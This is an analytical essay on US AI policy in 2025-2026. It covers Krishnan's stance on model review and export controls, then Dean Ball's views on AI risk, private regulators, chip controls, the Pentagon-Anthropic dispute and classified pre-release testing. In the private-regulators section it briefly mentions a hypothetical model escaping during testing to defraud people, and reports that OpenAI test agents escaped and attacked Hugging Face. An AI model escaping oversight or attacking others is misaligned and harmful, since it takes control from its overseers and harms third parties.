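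He said this after a month in which the government had held back two companies' models. In early June Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which officials could review the most capable models for up to 30 days. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the administration would have had to invoke an existing statute or get a new one from Congress to impose such a requirement lawfully.

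Export controls already have a statute behind them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it couldn't easily check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. In the meantime, OpenAI had confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations. The company said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026).

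When Quinn suggested that the administration had flip-flopped, Krishnan answered that "two things can be true at the exact same time": the government can reject a bureaucracy that makes companies apply for permission and still pause a model that threatens the power grid. He said officials had felt "caught by surprise" and wanted time to protect critical systems. Anthropic's models came back in less than three weeks, which gives his explanation some support.

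Six weeks after the government forced two models offline, Quinn asked Krishnan whether it could block a release under the new review programme. Krishnan called the matter "theoretical and moot", saying that the companies and the government want the same things.

That episode is central to the argument in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the journal Lawfare, that the United States now has licensing in practice. A company may decline a voluntary review, but it has seen what the Commerce Department can do to a model that worries officials. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, had already called the framework voluntary "in name only". The Center is a left-leaning think tank, but Ball reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation.

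The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covers and who is allowed to read it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the new arrangement was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. Krishnan is right that Trump has created no FDA for AI, but the arrangement has some of the FDA's power to delay a product and few of its published procedures. A drug company can at least read the FDA's rules and challenge a refusal in court.

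The June controls are also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He had criticised Biden for denying allies something "a teenager in America can get access to", and a ban on foreign users of Fable did the same. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warned that such measures could hand foreign sales to Chinese rivals, which would be the worst outcome by Krishnan's market-share metric.

### International regulation and self-regulation

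Krishnan is much more hostile to regulation from abroad. Quinn asked him about proposals for an international AI body, which China's president, Xi Jinping, has promoted. Krishnan said he was suspicious of the phrase itself. He argued that America leads in models, chips and data centres, so the race is "ours to lose". He thinks an international regulator would hand that lead to distant bureaucrats who don't have American interests at heart, and he expects it to produce something like Europe's cookie banners.

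This is a good objection to a badly designed regulator, but it doesn't address dangers that cross borders. If a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model that can hack as well as Mythos, anyone can download it, and a voluntary American framework gives the US government no power over the company. Quinn brought up the scientists who called for international control of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, but Krishnan didn't take up the comparison.

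Krishnan likes a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organisation, and would want companies from allied countries to take part. He compares it to the Motion Picture Association of America, through which Hollywood rates its own films to keep the government from doing so. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, uses a stricter body as the comparison, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is private but works under federal supervision and can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. A film studio, by contrast, can release a film without a rating. A self-regulator for AI will need powers closer to FINRA's to stop a dangerous release, and Krishnan didn't say whether he would accept that. A draft executive order on self-regulation circulated in the White House in August 2026 and then stalled, according to Transformer's *Think people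 hate AI now*.

### Ties to venture capital

Krishnan's critics attribute his trust in the industry to his ties to Andreessen Horowitz, where he was a partner until November 2024. The Revolving Door Project discusses his record alongside the firm's political activity. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign and $12.5 million to a cryptocurrency campaign fund. In August 2025, while Krishnan was in office, the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds with more than $100 million that Transformer described as a way to discourage AI regulation. The Next Web asked whether the firm's influence would continue through whatever Krishnan set up next.

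The overlap of interests is large, because Krishnan's old firm invests in AI start-ups and gains from lighter state regulation whatever his motives. None of this shows that he changed a policy to benefit the firm. He may have held the same views before he joined it, and Sacks, who recruited him, presumably knew what they were. The overlap matters more now that he reportedly plans to raise $500 million to invest in AI companies, since he told Quinn that he still talks to friends in the administration "all the time".

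The Revolving Door Project's profile includes no response from Krishnan. Quinn was well placed to ask him for one but didn't raise the subject. Quinn told listeners at the start that his law firm represents Andreessen Horowitz.

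## Ball's views on AI risk and who should govern it

### The Republican case for AI safety

In November 2024, after Trump won the election, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Republicans were far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He called this an opportunity, not a prediction, and expected the new administration to be sceptical of AI regulation in general. But he disagreed with the many people worried about catastrophic risk who expected the administration to ignore it.

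Ball started from a complaint about the Biden administration. He thought its officials used every policy to advance all their other goals, which made narrow technical work almost impossible. His main example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which advises companies to consult environmental groups, civil society organisations and affected communities, among others, before they release or use AI. The framework is voluntary, but state legislators had started writing it into bills. Ball thought this breadth had turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some wanted to close the US AI Safety Institute. But the Biden administration had founded that institute and had made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, so it could evidently do some focused work on catastrophic risk while pursuing its other goals.

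Ball took his account of the parties from the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins. They describe the Democrats as a coalition of social groups that each want something concrete, and the Republicans as an ideological movement whose leaders win support by professing broad values. Ball inferred that a Republican president could hire good technical people and leave them to study the risks. But Republicans have interest groups too, including the technology investors who financed Trump's campaign and wanted light regulation. Republicans also attach cultural causes to AI policy, as with the order against "woke AI" that came with Ball's Action Plan.

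He also had hopes for Trump himself. Trump could read the polls and was close to Elon Musk, and Trump's daughter Ivanka had promoted *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting very powerful AI within a few years. But that December Jon Askonas, a politics professor with good Republican connections, appeared on the podcast Ball co-hosted and predicted that existential risk would not be a priority (AI Summer's *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era* (2025)). His prediction held for more than a year, until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House in spring 2026.

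Finally, Ball considered the risk still mostly theoretical, so he thought scientists should study it before legislators acted. But the danger may arrive before the research is finished.

Ball was still making the case in September 2025, when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. "The AI doomers are actually more at home on the political right," he said. He thought progressive critics of AI disliked technology companies too much to believe those companies were about to build anything momentous.

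Some Republicans had by then rebelled against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in Trump's main budget bill. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Another figure on the right called the AI industry's work one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". These objections support Ball's view that Republicans respond to AI as a question of values, though Paxton was worried about children, not catastrophe.

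Ball had tried to write the Action Plan for Republicans who didn't yet share his expectations. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* in June 2026, he said he drafted it for Washington officials as they thought in 2025, but hoped they would reread it once they took advanced AI more seriously and find that it meant more than they had thought. That may be why the plan cites the needs of military commanders to justify research on controlling AI.

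### What he fears

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or perhaps 90%. He used the term to mean a system better than the best humans at all cognitive tasks. He doubted that such a system would be almost godlike, because some problems require access to the physical world, where equipment takes decades to replace. Some of the navy's nuclear submarines, for example, will stay in service until the 2050s.

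He thought it unlikely that such a system would turn on humanity. He argued that the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses, and that more intelligent beings tend to look for arrangements that benefit both sides. An AI that wanted power would therefore try to create a great deal of economic value. This is less reassuring than he seems to think, because an AI that came to control the economy by trading would have as much power as one that seized it. Ball admitted that it would be very hard to tell such a world from one in which researchers had solved the alignment problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

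He took other dangers more seriously. One was deliberate misuse, and he mocked the idea that holding the culprit liable for a pandemic would be enough: "I look forward to suing them." Another was that AI would do nearly all intellectual work, leaving a few people to live off their property and the rest to provide one another with personal services. He compared this to the invention of farming, which some evidence suggests left people shorter and worse fed for a very long time, though he acknowledged that scholars dispute this.

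He still opposed most proposals for regulating AI, because he feared that early rules would commit the country to the wrong solution. Rules against open-weight models, for instance, might reduce one risk but leave a few companies with far too much power.

### Private regulators

When Ball resigned, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Action Plan rested on the idea that the private sector would lead in developing AI, "including many crucial aspects of its governance". Private governance is hard to find in the plan's passages on risk, which give nearly all the work to government. It is much clearer in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal Ball published in April 2025, the month he joined the White House.

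Under this proposal, Congress or a state legislature would set up a commission that licenses private regulators. A federal commission would include the directors of NIST and OSTP, along with appointees of Congress and the president. An AI developer could choose to join one of the regulators, which would write safety and security standards, test models and audit the company once a year. In return, the developer would get protection from tort suits (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that its customers do with its models. It would lose that protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

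Ball argued that courts are badly suited to dealing with harms from AI. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used the phone, and he expected AI to be used at least as widely. Liability for negligence depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen a harm, but almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He also considered lawsuits wasteful, citing estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. He wanted several regulators because competition would keep costs down and let them try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor companies. He took much of the idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and disclosed that the scheme would cover Anthropic, which Clark co-founded.

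Companies might all choose the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would strip all its clients of protection. A careful company would then have good reason to avoid a lax regulator. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so one revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits, and a commission might never dare to revoke a licence. Ball called it a blunt instrument. A milder variant in his paper looks more practical. It would weaken or remove the protection once the damage passed a threshold, such as $500 million.

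In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht liked the market-driven approach but thought it had limits for transformative AI and in places where governments treat AI as a security matter. Events in 2026 made the second limit look serious.

The shield would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes during testing and starts defrauding people online, and wrote that the company "could and likely should face tort liability". In July 2026, the month he joined OpenAI, its test agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

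### The laws he supports

In *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in Hyperdimensional on 18 September 2025, Ball explained how he decides whether to back a law. He expected somebody to build transformative AI between 2029 and 2035, though he was very unsure of the date. He thought existing models could not pursue a goal over long periods or keep learning from experience. He was willing to let such guesses affect his personal decisions, but he wanted much more confidence before recommending a policy that would burden millions of people.

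Ball opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, because models couldn't yet reason well enough to worry him, but he publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. OpenAI then released o1, its first reasoning model. After using it for a few weeks, Ball decided it was the advance he had described, and a year later he supported the successor bill, SB 53. That law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

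Ball named in advance the evidence that would change his mind and then acted on it, which few commentators do. But his example also shows the weakness of waiting for evidence. OpenAI released o1 about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Ball made up his mind too late to affect the bill, and California had no replacement for a year. He would reply that the delay produced a better law. SB 1047 identified dangerous models partly by the computing power used to train them, and reasoning models made that measure outdated almost at once. He prefers rules that apply to the company as a whole, including the models it uses only internally.

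Ball has been less definite about preemption. In April 2025 he wanted the federal government to enact his private-regulator scheme so that one standard applied everywhere, but he designed it so that states could enact it first. By June 2026 he was praising the states as laboratories. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the transparency provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were converging. He thought the real danger of a patchwork came from messier laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI mental-health services.

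### Chip controls

Ball supports export controls on chips, with reservations. In his April 2025 paper, he wrote that Biden's controls had worked reasonably well, but that they gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and that the controls would stop working once it did. Within about two years, the controls also grew from a narrow set of products for China into the worldwide Framework for AI Diffusion, as buyers found ways around the rules. Supporters of the controls mostly accept that China will still build frontier models, and hope to stop it from using AI throughout its economy. Ball found this goal sensible, but pointed out that achieving it would help little if a single frontier model is a weapon.

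He rejected proposals to build monitoring into chips, because hackers could also use any access the government mandated. He was more favourable to controls on the machines that make chips. In November 2025 he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Artifacts of a Busy Week* that the American rules were sound but allies had not matched them. The Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the world's immersion lithography machines, an older type that can still produce fairly advanced chips.

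Ball cares as much about how predictable rules are as how strict they are. While he was in government, foreign partners told him they feared the Americans would turn the models off when angry. He said the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models came with "about 90 minutes' notice", and he considered them the worst departure from the spirit of the Action Plan.

### A forecast about data centres

In 2025 Ball told Statecraft that one of his "highest-conviction bets" was that hostility to AI would take the form of local campaigns against data centres, not new regulation.

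The part about data centres has held up very well. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly every one (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026).

Ball correctly predicted where opposition to AI would be fiercest, but he was wrong to think that legislators would leave the rest of AI alone. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois had banned AI therapy before Ball made the forecast. He could fairly answer that SB 53 is no sign of hostility, since he supported it himself, but that answer doesn't apply to the Illinois ban.

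### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Ball publicly broke with the administration in March 2026 over a military contract. He recounted the dispute on the podcast EconTalk (transcript, Hoover Institution, 2026). In 2024 the Defense Department agreed to use Anthropic's model Claude for classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that find and kill targets without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract to as much as $200 million in summer 2025 and kept both limits. That autumn the Pentagon's Emil Michael reviewed the contract and demanded the right to "all lawful use". Anthropic dropped many of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two.

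On 4 March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Rosen (2026) calls the move unprecedented against an American company in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to forbid contractors to do any business with Anthropic. In his essay "Clawed", Ball called the threat an attempt at "corporate murder" and the whole affair a "death rattle of the old republic". Gizmodo quoted both phrases in *‘Corporate Murder’*.

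Ball agreed with Anthropic that the law on surveillance is out of date. The government can legally buy location data that weather apps collect from people's phones. Most people were protected because no agency had enough analysts to study them all, and AI removes that limit. For the sake of argument, though, Ball conceded that the Pentagon could insist on all lawful use. He objected to the punishment. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, but the Pentagon had set out to damage Anthropic's business with others. He saw that as an attack on private property, and thought it might also violate the First Amendment because officials kept mentioning Anthropic's liberal politics.

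His host, Russ Roberts, raised the counterargument that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may do to protect the country. That is a good reason to cancel a contract, but it hardly justifies a designation that governments normally reserve for companies from hostile countries. Ball later said he would have resigned over the designation if he had still been in the White House.

### Secret tests

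In *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball predicted that AI-assisted hacking would become a real danger by about the end of 2026 and that the government would do very little about it. He was right about the danger, but the government did a good deal about it, and he disliked much of what it did.

Ball's most serious criticism is of the voluntary programme for testing models before release, which Trump ordered in June 2026. The details were to be classified, and the intelligence agencies, in practice the National Security Agency (NSA), would run the tests. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that officials could end up testing models the public doesn't know exist against standards nobody may disclose. He warned that a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president. He also thought such a monopoly would lead to bad decisions,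 because a small group of officials can't replace the millions of people who work out how to live with a new technology by trying it and arguing about it.

Ball does not object to testing itself. His April 2025 paper listed pre-release access for national-security tests among its safeguards, and the Action Plan gave the work to CAISI, a civilian body. The case for the NSA is that it knows more about hacking than almost anyone, and that some tests must stay secret because a published test on biological weapons could teach people to make them. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish which models the programme covers and what counts as failing. Ball also acknowledged in the NSA's favour that, according to press reports, it had kept its own contract with Anthropic and respected the limits that the Pentagon rejected.

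### The move to OpenAI

Ball announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, and he started in July. He leads a new team called Strategic Futures, which works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. A separate department handles lobbying. His team is supposed to look six to twelve months ahead and work closely with the company's researchers.

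Ball regards frontier AI companies as a new centre of political and economic power, and said he could no longer think clearly about them without being inside one. The most important decisions will increasingly concern models that a company uses internally, above all to speed up its own research, and rules that apply only on public release don't cover that use. OpenAI planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. Ball expects this kind of self-improvement to be gradual, but he wants companies to be careful with it. He was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission promise not to treat a narrow agreement between companies to slow down as an illegal cartel.

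Ball has an obvious conflict of interest. He joined OpenAI less than a year after the White House published the strategy he had drafted, and Axios noted that a company already good at handling Washington had gained someone who knows the government. His private-regulator scheme would protect OpenAI from lawsuits, and the secret tests he opposes would be run on OpenAI's models. He published the scheme more than a year before he joined, so the job can't explain it. But he gave his warning about the tests in an interview in which he also discussed the job and accused Anthropic, now a competitor, of presenting anti-competitive limits on Fable's output as safety measures.

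There is also some evidence of Ball's independence from OpenAI. He had defended Anthropic against the Pentagon when OpenAI was agreeing to supply the Pentagon with models for classified work. He says he has kept the right to publish his own views, and OpenAI did not ask to review the interview before it came out. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that "we won't always agree on everything". Public criticism of OpenAI on an important issue would be stronger evidence.

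### The Harvard lecture

Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, three months into the job. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he expected cyberattacks involving AI to become faster and more severe, and much of frontier AI governance to be "built in a state of crisis". The quoted remarks include no plan for avoiding this. This prediction is awkward for someone who wants to wait for good evidence before regulating, since a crisis is when legislators are most likely to pass the hasty, lasting rules he fears.

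Most of the lecture was about what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry, that AI will gradually take over companies and governments because it will become more intelligent than people and so better at running them. He said people accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I despise the silent consensus," he said. He wanted people to use AI to extend their own abilities, and complained that the industry had no positive vision of future institutions.

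His evidence was that AI has displaced people more slowly than its believers expected. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is a fair point about their forecasts, but it shows only that employers have been slow to replace people with the systems they have, not what will happen once a company run entirely by AI can undercut one run by humans.

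Ball conceded that he might be wrong about this. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, he said, much of what liberalism rests on might have to "go out the window". Thirteen months earlier, in *How I Approach AI Policy*, he had predicted that in virtually every sector open to them, such companies would outcompete firms that still relied on people, and that they would set up elsewhere if the United States didn't allow them.
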